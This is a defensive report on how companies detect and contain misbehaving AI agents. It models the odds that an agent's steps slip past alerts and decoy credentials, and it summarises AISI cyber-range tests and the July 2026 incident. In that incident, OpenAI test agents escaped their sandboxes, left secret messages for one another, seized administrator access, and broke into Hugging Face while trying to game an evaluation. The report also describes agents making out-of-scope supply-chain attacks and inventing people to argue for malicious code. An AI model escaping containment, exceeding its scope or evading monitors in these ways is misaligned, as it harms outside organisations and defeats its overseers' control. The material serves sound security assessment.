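Companies can easily collect some logs and miss the ones that matter. *HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) explains that in a Windows network, only the domain controllers record authentication, the step in which an account proves its identity. The machine that the account then enters keeps a separate record of the login. A company that gathers logs from every ordinary server but not from its domain controllers will miss the authentication records. Liu and colleagues could not test their detection system on one public dataset because the dataset had no domain controller logs.

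A missing log can also create a false alarm. One sign of a stolen Kerberos ticket is that someone uses it with no record of anyone requesting it first. If the company has lost the record of an employee's original request, her ordinary login will look like an attack.

Receiving logs late is less harmful than never receiving them, provided the rules still examine them. If a connection fails at 01:00 and the file server stores its records until the connection returns at 05:00, the rule fires almost four hours late. On a weeknight this delay makes no difference, because the analyst opens the alert at 07:30 either way, but it would matter a great deal to a company with analysts on duty all night.

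#### Too many alerts

Liu and colleagues reproduced three known attacks on small Windows networks, each with three or four target machines, and ran detection rules from three widely used public collections:

| Rule collection | Attacks missed | False alarms in each test |
|---|---|---|
| Chronicle | 3 of 3 | 14 to 37 |
| Elastic | 2 of 3 | 148 to 213 |
| Sigma | 0 of 3 | 417 to 605 |

The rules with few false alarms missed attacks because they looked for very specific details or exempted programs that are usually harmless. Sigma's broader rules caught every attack, but an analyst spending five minutes on each alarm would need 35 to 50 hours to read the false ones from a single test. A rule that catches more attacks can therefore shorten the time until an alarm but lengthen the review that follows. Three attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate for any of these collections, and a real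 company would normally turn off its noisiest rules.

Liu and colleagues' HADES system caught all three attacks with at most two false alarms per test. It starts investigating only when an intruder appears to be moving between machines, so it would miss the invoice agent if the agent misused the payment system without moving on to other machines.

CrowdStrike filters alerts on a much larger scale. Its systems analyse seven trillion events a day and produce about 14 million "leads" from them, which are signs that might deserve investigation. AI does much of the sorting, since no team of people could read that many. CrowdStrike's threat hunters send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. CrowdStrike also reports that AI agents now trigger leads at 2.5 times the rate that humans do. This suggests that defenders will often have to pick out an alert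 about a misbehaving agent from many alerts about agents doing their jobs. The higher rate does not show that agents are 2.5 times as likely to do harm, because most leads come to nothing.

#### Recognising a valid account

An analyst who opens the right alert may still dismiss it, because a login with a stolen password looks much like the employee's own. In one simulated attack, Liu and colleagues found that linking machines through ordinary login records would produce 479 connections to and from a mail server, of which only four belonged to the attack. They separated the intruder's activity from the employee's using the number that Windows gives to each login session.

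That method may not help with the invoice agent. The agent is the legitimate user of its account, and it may take both normal and unauthorised actions in the same session. To recognise a problem, the analyst needs to know what the agent was supposed to be doing that night, which the monitoring software may not show.

A company could avoid waiting for an analyst by having the software stop the agent as soon as a rule fires. This would cut the weekend delay to minutes, but it is practical only if the rule is rarely wrong. With as many false alarms as Sigma produced, the software would stop the agent so often that few invoices would get paid.

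### The chance that no alert fires

An agent that takes several steps gives the monitoring software several chances to notice it. Let *dᵢ* be the chance that step *i* sets off an alert. The chance that the step passes silently is then 1 − *dᵢ*. If the steps are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass silently is the product

P(no alert) = (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂) … (1 − *dₙ*).

The wholesaler's agent can reach the customer database in four steps. Suppose the company estimates the chance of an alert as 5% at the invoice application, where the agent logs in every night, and higher at systems it has no reason to visit:

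| Step | Chance of an alert, *d* | Chance of no alert so far |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice application | 0.05 | 0.950 |
| File server | 0.20 | 0.760 |
| Backup server | 0.30 | 0.532 |
| Customer database | 0.40 | 0.319 |

The agent has about a 32% chance of completing the whole path without an alert (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.319). The other 68% includes cases where the only alert comes at the last step, when the agent is already in the customer database. The agent has a 53% chance of reaching the backup server without an alert.

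These figures include alerts that nobody reads or believes. If an analyst recognised each alert as a real problem only half the time, the chance of recognition at each step would be *d*/2. Under the same independence assumption, the agent would have a 60% chance of completing the path without anyone recognising it.

#### When one failure silences every step

The product is correct only if a missed alert at one step says nothing about the next. Suppose all four systems send their records through the same log collector, and the collector is down 10% of the time. The values of *d* apply while it works. While it is down, no step can set off an alert, so the agent is certain to pass silently:

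P(no alert) = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.319 = 0.387.

The chance of no alert rises from 32% to 39%, partly because 10% of the monitoring is lost and partly because it is lost at every step at once. If each system had its own collector, and each was down 10% of the time independently of the others, the chance would be 36.6%.

Sharing a collector matters more on longer paths. Suppose the agent needed 12 steps, with the same four values of *d* repeated three times. The chance of no alert would be about 3% using the original values, 5% with separate collectors, and 13% with a shared one. Assuming any outage lasts for the whole path, the chance with a shared collector stays at 10% or more however many steps the agent takes.

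Without knowing how the alerts are related, an assessor can therefore conclude from the four values of *d* only that the chance of no alert is between 5% and 60%. The upper limit is 60% because the last step sets off an alert 40% of the time. The lower limit is 5% because the chance of at least one alert can't exceed the sum of the four individual chances, which is 95%.

Alerts can fail together because of people as well as shared software. If the invoice agent sets off many false alarms, a tired administrator may exempt its account from the rules, which would reduce *d* at every step. An analyst who decides that the first alert is harmless may close the next three without reading them. But an analyst who takes the first alert seriously will look harder at whatever comes next.

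The simulation that estimates reach can include these shared causes by setting once per trial whether the collector is working and whether the agent's account is exempt. The 10% figure still applies only if outages are unrelated to the agent. Mandiant reports that skilled intruders clear system logs to hide their actions, and recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and setting an alert for when they stop arriving. If the invoice agent could switch off the collector, the company's usual outage rate would be a poor guide to whether the collector would be working during an incident.

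## What controlled tests show about speed and detection

The chances of an alert in the wholesaler example were guesses. A company can measure them by running an agent on a copy of its network, or by hiring people to imitate an intruder on the real one. Beyond the existence of a path, which a graph already shows, a test can show whether an agent completes the path, how long it takes, how often an agent given a different job starts down it, and whether the defenders notice. Published tests tend to measure one or two of these at a time, under quite different conditions.

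### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with four subnets and about 20 hosts, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model.

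In May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By July, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the best result on the range. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 completions to 6 is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because if both versions had the same true success rate, nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

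The Last Ones had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert, so the models gained nothing by avoiding detection. AISI repeated this caveat about its ranges in July. It concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. Each unfinished attempt stopped after the model had used 100 million tokens (pieces of text, not login tokens). Performance was still improving at that point, so some of these attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

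AISI has since built harder ranges. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted route to the target. The run counts below come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

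| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

GPT-5.6 Sol led on The Last Ones but failed every time on Zero Energy, so success on a weak network poorly predicts success on a strong one.

SpecterOps, the company behind BloodHound, helped AISI build Zero Energy. A reachability calculation using the designers' records would presumably have found no path to the target, but the models found paths by forming and testing hypotheses about the hardened services and building their own tools. Reachability calculations miss such paths unless the assessor assumes that some control fails.

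Several conditions made the range easier than AISI intended. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal services from the start, though they had no login credentials. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and, because of a technical conflict, turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. Automated protection software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. But the range also had none of the old, forgotten systems that make real networks easier to attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the range may be more secure than many live networks. He also says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

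GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On an ordinary weeknight, the wholesaler contained its agent after 7 hours and 20 minutes, which would have stopped a median run but not the fastest one. If the agent went wrong early on a Saturday, containment would take more than 55 hours, and the median run of either model would finish before then.

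The invoice agent would probably need far less time than the models on Zero Energy, because it doesn't have to look for unknown weaknesses as they did. An assessor should time the agent on the path in the company's own graph.

### Capability and propensity

AISI told the models to attack these ranges, so the results measure capability (what an agent can do when directed), not propensity (how often it does something nobody asked for). Capability matters most if an attacker manipulates the invoice agent, because the attacker supplies the direction. Otherwise, the likelihood of harm depends on propensity.

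AISI accidentally got some evidence about agents' propensity to act without permission. In July it tested seven models on two cyber ranges, in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, which were directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

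| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within scope. The error can't fully explain this behavior, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

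Dividing the counts gives 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these percentages are not usable as rates. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity. That agent left accounts and files for others, and later agents found and used them. The nine affected runs therefore provide much less evidence than nine independent runs would.

According to the report, AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, which came on the morning of 28 July. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July, so containment may have taken about three days from the first unauthorised action. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents.

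AISI then tested for this behaviour deliberately in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results from September. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers and counted completed supply-chain attacks on targets outside the agent's scope. In such an attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

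Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company could easily recreate this by accident. If the wholesaler's agent asks a question at 02:00 and a default reply tells it to carry on, the approval step may be worse than having no approval step, because the logs will show that the agent asked and received an answer.

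AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of this test. A model that detects it is in a simulation might attack more freely because nothing is at stake, or behave better because someone is watching. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 29.2%.

#### Why OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another scope test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. Astra looks much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in this one:

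| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

(OpenAI's 48% is for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards.)

Both results can be correct, since the tests count different actions in different settings. OpenAI based its test on the July Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents left a cyber evaluation and broke into another company's systems. A model trained to avoid a known failure may do well on tests that resemble it and badly on others. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether this happened with Astra. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. It acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such evaluations show.

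Assessors should give AISI's result more weight. A completed attack in a test shows that the model will sometimes carry one out, at least in a simulation, but a score of 0% in one setting doesn't show what the model would do in others.

#### What a production setup changes

After the July intrusion, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its scope while working on the same kind of task. In preliminary experiments, running the model in a production harness with a production system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) could cut the rate more than a hundredfold compared with the much lighter prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

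That effect is very large and may well be real, but there are several reasons not to copy the figure into an assessment. OpenAI attributes the effect to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of its report and to the Codex harness, which runs its coding agent, in another. The experiments changed the harness and the prompt together, so they don't show which one mattered. OpenAI writes that the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. A company that builds its own harness would need to measure the rate itself, and the result doesn't cover an agent that somebody is actively manipulating.

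A better prompt doesn't shrink the reachable set, so an assessor should lower only the estimated likelihood of the agent going wrong.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI applied it to records of the intrusion afterwards and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This is a fair test of whether auto-review can recognize dangerous actions, but the agents in those records had no reviewer and might have acted differently with one.

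Difficult tasks make the behaviour more common. The evaluation that led to the intrusion had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 are 22% of the tasks, but they account for 93% of the ones that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. A company that tests its agent only on routine work will probably underestimate how often the behaviour occurs. The wholesaler should include invoices that the agent can't process, such as one with a missing purchase order, and see what it does.

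### Timing the defenders

A red team imitates attackers with the target's consent. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent one against two organisations at the same time, using the same methods, and published the results in August 2026. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at a water operator cut the affected machines off from the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At a government services body, nobody responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed.

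Alerts did fire at the second organisation, but IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* explains that they were mixed in with many false or unimportant ones, and staff dismissed one real alert because nobody could work out who owned the server. Staff were slow to recognise the real alerts, so faster detection software would not have helped. For an AI agent, the equivalent precaution is a record that the analyst on duty can find, showing who owns the agent and what it should be doing.

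*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a water operator passed CISA's exercise and a government organisation failed it, but the operator's pass covers only the first half. CISA's team then switched to a test that assumes the intruder is already inside. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the security staff intercepted only part of that activity. By the end, according to IntelFusions, the team had taken over the Windows domain at both organisations and reached the systems that each considered most sensitive.

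The second half is the better guide to an AI agent, which also starts inside the network. The times of 2 to 20 minutes are for an unfamiliar program starting on an office workstation, which is fairly easy to recognise. They would be optimistic for the invoice agent logging in to a file server with a valid account.

Tests of security products are narrower in scope. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs ATT&CK Evaluations, which imitate the methods of known attackers step by step in a laboratory and record what each product detects. These results help estimate the chance that a given step triggers an alert, but not how long the alert would go unread at the wholesaler, where the person who has to read it starts work at 07:30.

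#### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that looks useful but that nobody has any legitimate reason to use. The company leaves it where an intruder would look and sets an alert for any attempt to log in with it. An ordinary rule has to separate a suspicious login from thousands of normal ones, while a decoy has no normal logins, so nearly every alert deserves attention. (An employee tidying up old files may still try one out of curiosity.)

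Suppose the wholesaler puts three decoy keys on the file server beside the real shared key, and an agent that can't tell them apart tries them in random order. The agent has a 75% chance of trying a decoy before it finds the real key. Without the decoys, it had a 32% chance of triggering no alerts on the four-step path to the customer database. If trying a decoy always triggers an alert, that chance falls to 8% (0.319 × 0.25).

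The decoy may share a weakness with the other alerts. If its alert travels through the same log collector, which is down 10% of the time, the agent's chance of passing silently is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.172,

or about 17%. Most of that now comes from the collector, so the company would gain more by giving the decoy its own alert channel than by adding more decoys.

Decoy credentials trigger an alert only when someone tries to use them. An agent doesn't need a decoy to copy customer records it can already access or to submit a false payment with its own token. A test should record separately whether the agent used the decoy, whether the alert fired and when somebody acted on it. The company can check the alert every day with a short script, and needs the agent only to test whether it uses the decoy.

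### Trials that end with no detection

Average detection times can mislead. In CISA's results, the average for the machines that staff isolated is about 11 minutes, but it leaves out the organisation where nobody responded.

Suppose the wholesaler runs ten trials, each lasting eight hours from the agent's first unauthorised action. Staff detect the agent in seven trials, after 12, 20, 35, 50, 90, 150 and 240 minutes, and miss it in three. (All of these numbers are invented.)

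| Statistic | Detected trials only | All ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 50 minutes | 2 hours |
| Mean | 85 minutes | Unknown, at least 3 hours 24 minutes |

The three trials in which staff missed the agent have the longest detection times whatever their exact values, so the median still falls between 90 and 150 minutes. The mean depends on how long those agents would have gone undetected, so the trials give only a minimum for it. If staff had missed the agent in six trials, the company could report only that the median was longer than eight hours.

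A report is more useful if it gives the share of trials still undetected at several times, such as 60% after one hour and 30% after four hours. If the company also records when staff stopped the agent, it can use the same method to estimate *S*(*t*), the chance that containment takes longer than *t*.

Trials sometimes end early for unrelated reasons, as one GPT-6 Astra run did when AISI's infrastructure failed. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, uses such a trial for as long as it lasted. At each time *tᵢ* when a detection occurs, let *nᵢ* be the number of trials still running undetected just before, and *mᵢ* the number detected at that moment. The estimated chance of remaining undetected beyond time *t* is the product, over all detections up to *t*, of

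1 − *mᵢ*/*nᵢ*.

Suppose the trial with a detection at 90 minutes had crashed at 60 minutes instead. Four detections in the first 50 minutes leave 6 of 10 trials, or 0.6. The crash removes one trial without changing the estimate. Five trials are still running at 150 minutes, so the detection there multiplies the estimate by 4/5, and the one at 240 minutes multiplies it by 3/4:

0.6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.36.

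Leaving out the crashed trial altogether would give 33%, and counting it as a miss would give 40%.

This works only if the reason for stopping has nothing to do with detection. If the company ends a trial when the agent reaches the customer database, it excludes the fast, quiet agents it most needs to know about. It should either let the trial continue or report three outcomes: staff detected the agent first, the agent reached the database first, or neither happened within the time allowed.

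### How much ten trials can rule out

Now suppose the staff catch the agent in all ten trials. If the true chance of a miss is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of ten trials with no miss is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The largest *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

A team that misses about one agent in four would still get a perfect score in 5% of such tests. Ruling out lower miss rates takes many more trials:

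| Trials with no misses | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

The first row applies to the water operator's three isolated machines, if we treat them as independent trials. The same formula applies to successful attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. This uncertainty hardly changes the conclusion about Zero Energy, but it matters more for claims about rare behaviour. If a model went out of scope 48% of the time without safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would mean a rate below 0.48%, and a tester would need 623 runs without a failure to establish that.

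The attacks in such a test can be cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 59 runs on a range like Zero Energy would cost about $9,900. Staff time costs more. Staff who know that a test is under way will also watch more carefully than usual, so the company should mix the trials in with ordinary weeks and not tell staff which weeks include one.

Similar trials provide less information than the formula assumes. If the wholesaler runs the same script ten times on a Tuesday afternoon and the same rule catches it each time, it learns a lot about how that rule performs on Tuesday afternoons but almost nothing about detection on a Saturday night. Ten trials spread over different nights, analysts and tasks would still leave a possible miss rate of 26%, but that figure would apply to conditions much closer to those in which the agent works.

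## What agents reached in recent incidents, and when defenders noticed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Few real incidents have public records this detailed of what the agents reached and when people noticed. OpenAI published a technical report with a table of events. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and gave a fuller account on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

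OpenAI and Hugging Face were each describing their own failures. METR had no such stake, but its investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, and it let OpenAI redact non-public information. It also had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on some of the times. The agents took over an outside machine on 9 July and used it as a base. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's records show them running commands there with full control at 04:01 UTC, while OpenAI first confirms full control at 11:34.

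The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a piece of software through a given flaw and bring back a string of text, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible, and agents given one often looked for a way to cheat. Hugging Face concludes, in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the agents attacked it because they inferred that it might host the solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but believed that the program would also check how they got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI never implemented that check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

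An assessor who tried to predict these agents' targets from their assigned task would hardly have named Hugging Face's production systems.

### OpenAI's timeline

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. Agents often need to install software, so the sandboxes could fetch it through an internal package service called Artifactory. Many sandboxes used the same credential for this service. All times below are in UTC.

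| Time | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After the package service fails, staff open a security incident, and take the service offline later that day |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt package service comes online |
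| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity linked to the package service |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

On 27 June, monitoring caught an agent scanning the network. Staff investigated and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get further into the network, but the staff still let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but scanning a network is roughly what a hacking test should produce, so the activity may have looked like part of the job. The invoice agent's analyst would have the same difficulty spotting a suspicious login from an account that logs in every night.

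OpenAI could therefore claim to have detected the compromise within 28 hours, counting from the administrator access on 26 June to the end of the next day. Detection took almost nine days if it means that someone recognised a problem that needed a response.

The response on 5 July dealt with only part of the problem. OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential, and blocked the paths it knew the agents had used. But the incident response leaders did not know that agents had built a message board or understand why it mattered, although the staff who handled the June alert had seen the board and another internal team had noticed it around 26 May. Agents then found another previously unknown flaw in the rebuilt service and were back on the internet less than 47 hours after it came online.

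The agents that set off the alert on 19 July ran on a different internal model from the agents whose attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. They regained administrator access with a signing key and software that earlier agents had left in the package service. Stopping an agent does not remove what it has left for others, so containing one also requires searching the places where it could write data.

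Staff stopped the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after that alert. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. They had full control of an underlying server by 15:59 and had created a new administrator account by 16:48. A person or an automated system could have prevented all of this by stopping the runs within about two and a half hours of the alert.

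The date when OpenAI finished containing the agents is less clear. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the model family behind the intrusion, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion almost by accident. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two that it found in its own investigation. Willison also highlights this exchange in a timeline compiled from OpenAI's conference talk about the incident. The two companies had been in touch on 17 July, but only because OpenAI, as a customer, wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

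OpenAI now uses software to monitor agents' reasoning in more of its research. It claims this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after learning exactly what the behaviour looked like. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This change seems more relevant to the decision in June, because under the old arrangement the agents kept running unless someone decided to stop them.

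### Hugging Face's timeline

The agents got into Hugging Face through its workers, programs that process the datasets users upload. The workers run in clusters, groups of machines that Kubernetes software manages together. Most of the times below come from OpenAI's event table, but the 22:43 and 14:14 entries come from noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

| Time | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|
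| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker returns its configuration to an agent, with credentials in it |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own command on a worker |
| 11 July, 22:43 | One stolen credential gives administrative access to several clusters |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after staff cut network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |

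OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, so they would have had that access by about 05:00 on Sunday 12 July. OpenAI dates the use of the stolen credential to around midnight, about an hour later than Hugging Face does.

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving a day. If the week began on Monday, it detected the intrusion on 13 July, and it must have done so before the agents' last action at 14:14 that day. That is about 43 to 58 hours after the agents first extracted credentials, at 04:38 on Saturday. If Hugging Face counts weeks from Sunday, detection could have been up to a day quicker. These dates fit the ones co-founder Thomas Wolf gave Reuters (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*).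 They also fit Hugging Face's own estimate that the agents were inside for roughly two and a half days, which is in the extracts posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

If defenders recognised the attack on Monday, the agents had already had administrative access to several clusters for at least 19 hours. Hugging Face would have had to stop them on Saturday night to prevent that access.

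Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack. According to noze, nobody connected them, and the system did not raise their priority as it should have. Hugging Face eventually caught the intrusion when software that uses a language model to sort alerts linked the signals. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend caused some of the delay.

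The records cover about 17,600 actions by the agents, including some before they reached Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. In the extracts posted by skybrian, Hugging Face says its staff had to find the successful path among thousands of failed attempts. In the wholesaler's calculation, every extra step gave the monitoring software another chance to raise an alert. By that logic, an agent that tried thousands of things should have been easy to catch, but more alerts help only if someone can work out which of them belong together.

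Hugging Face's defenders were only part of the reason the attack ended, so the full 58 hours is not a good measure of the company's time to containment. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. The number of recovered actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. If those runs had continued, Hugging Face might have faced a much larger attack on Monday morning, and cutting network access might have taken longer.

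Even with the dates known, one incident gives five different answers to how long detection took:

| Measure | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first alert | Administrator access, 26 June | 27 June | 4 to 28 hours |
| OpenAI recognises the compromise | Administrator access, 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's alert after the second escape | Internet access, 8 July | 19 July | 11.5 days |
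| OpenAI learns of the attack on Hugging Face | First stolen data, 11 July | 20 July | About 9 days |
| Hugging Face detects the attack | First stolen data, 11 July | 13 July | About 43 to 58 hours |

A company assessing its own agent is closer to OpenAI's position than to Hugging Face's, because it owns the agent and may have reasons to consider odd behaviour normal. Hugging Face had no such reasons, because the commands run on its servers came from an outsider.

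#### What the agents reached

The published figures for the agents' reach count different things:

| Figure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 41 workers | Ran code on them |
| About 54 cluster destinations | Listed them with a stolen credential |
| 181 devices | Could connect to them over Hugging Face's private network |
| 4 private code repositories | Copied them |
| 5 customer datasets | Read test solutions stored there |

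Only some of these figures measure control. The agents saw about 54 destinations on a list, but according to OpenAI's summary, they had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a highly privileged process in another. Reporting that they "compromised 54 clusters" would therefore be an exaggeration, but counting only the 41 workers would leave out the more serious access.

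The agents did less harm than this access allowed. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they read was the test solutions in those five datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that every destructive request the agents made to its cloud systems used a setting that only simulates the action. The agents also gained the ability to change source code. OpenAI reports that they opened a draft change and triggered an automated job, but that the change was never merged. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, perhaps because someone had already deleted the draft.

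An outsider who wanted to damage Hugging Face could have used the same access to delete data. The agents' goals partly limited the harm, so a blast-radius assessment should start from the access the agents had.

### What a graph drawn beforehand would have shown

Neither company has published a credential graph from before the attack, but the reports describe most of the facts such a graph would contain. The steps below are in approximate order:

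| Step | What the agents needed | On the graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange messages with each other | Permission to write to the package service | Yes, as influence between agents |
| Get from a sandbox to the internet | The package service's route outward, and an unknown flaw | The route, but not the flaw |
| Take over an outside machine | An application there that required no login | No |
| Sign in to Hugging Face as its users | Credentials exposed on the public internet | No |
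| Run code on a worker | Unknown flaws in dataset processing | Only as an assumed failure |
| Get from one worker to several clusters | A stored credential with too many privileges | Yes |
| Join Hugging Face's private network | A stored network key | Yes, if the graph treats the key as a source of routes |
| Copy private source code | A stored code-repository key and access to the private network | Yes |

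The most important fact inside Hugging Face was how a connector, a service through which staff manage access to clusters, was configured. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes it as misconfigured, with a single shared credential. According to noze, someone had mistakenly put the connector's account in the group with unrestricted control. A worker's account could read the connector's credential. An assessor who started the reachability calculation from any of those workers would have added the connector's credential on an early pass, and the clusters soon after.

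noze counts three techniques for lateral movement inside Hugging Face, all of which used stolen or forged identities and no software flaws. In its timeline, Hugging Face calls the individual weaknesses familiar and acknowledges that a capable human attacker could have found them.

At OpenAI, the graph would have had an arrow from every sandbox to the package service and another from the package service to the internet. Those arrows wouldn't mean that an agent could get online, because an ordinary user of the service could only request packages. A careful graph would give ordinary users and administrators separate points. But the graph would have shown that only this service separated many agents from the internet. An assessor who assumed that the service's controls had failed would have seen that every sandbox with access to it would gain internet access at once.

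The same assumption would have revealed a risk to OpenAI's other workloads, because they also installed software from the service. On 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted item in the service's store with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it.

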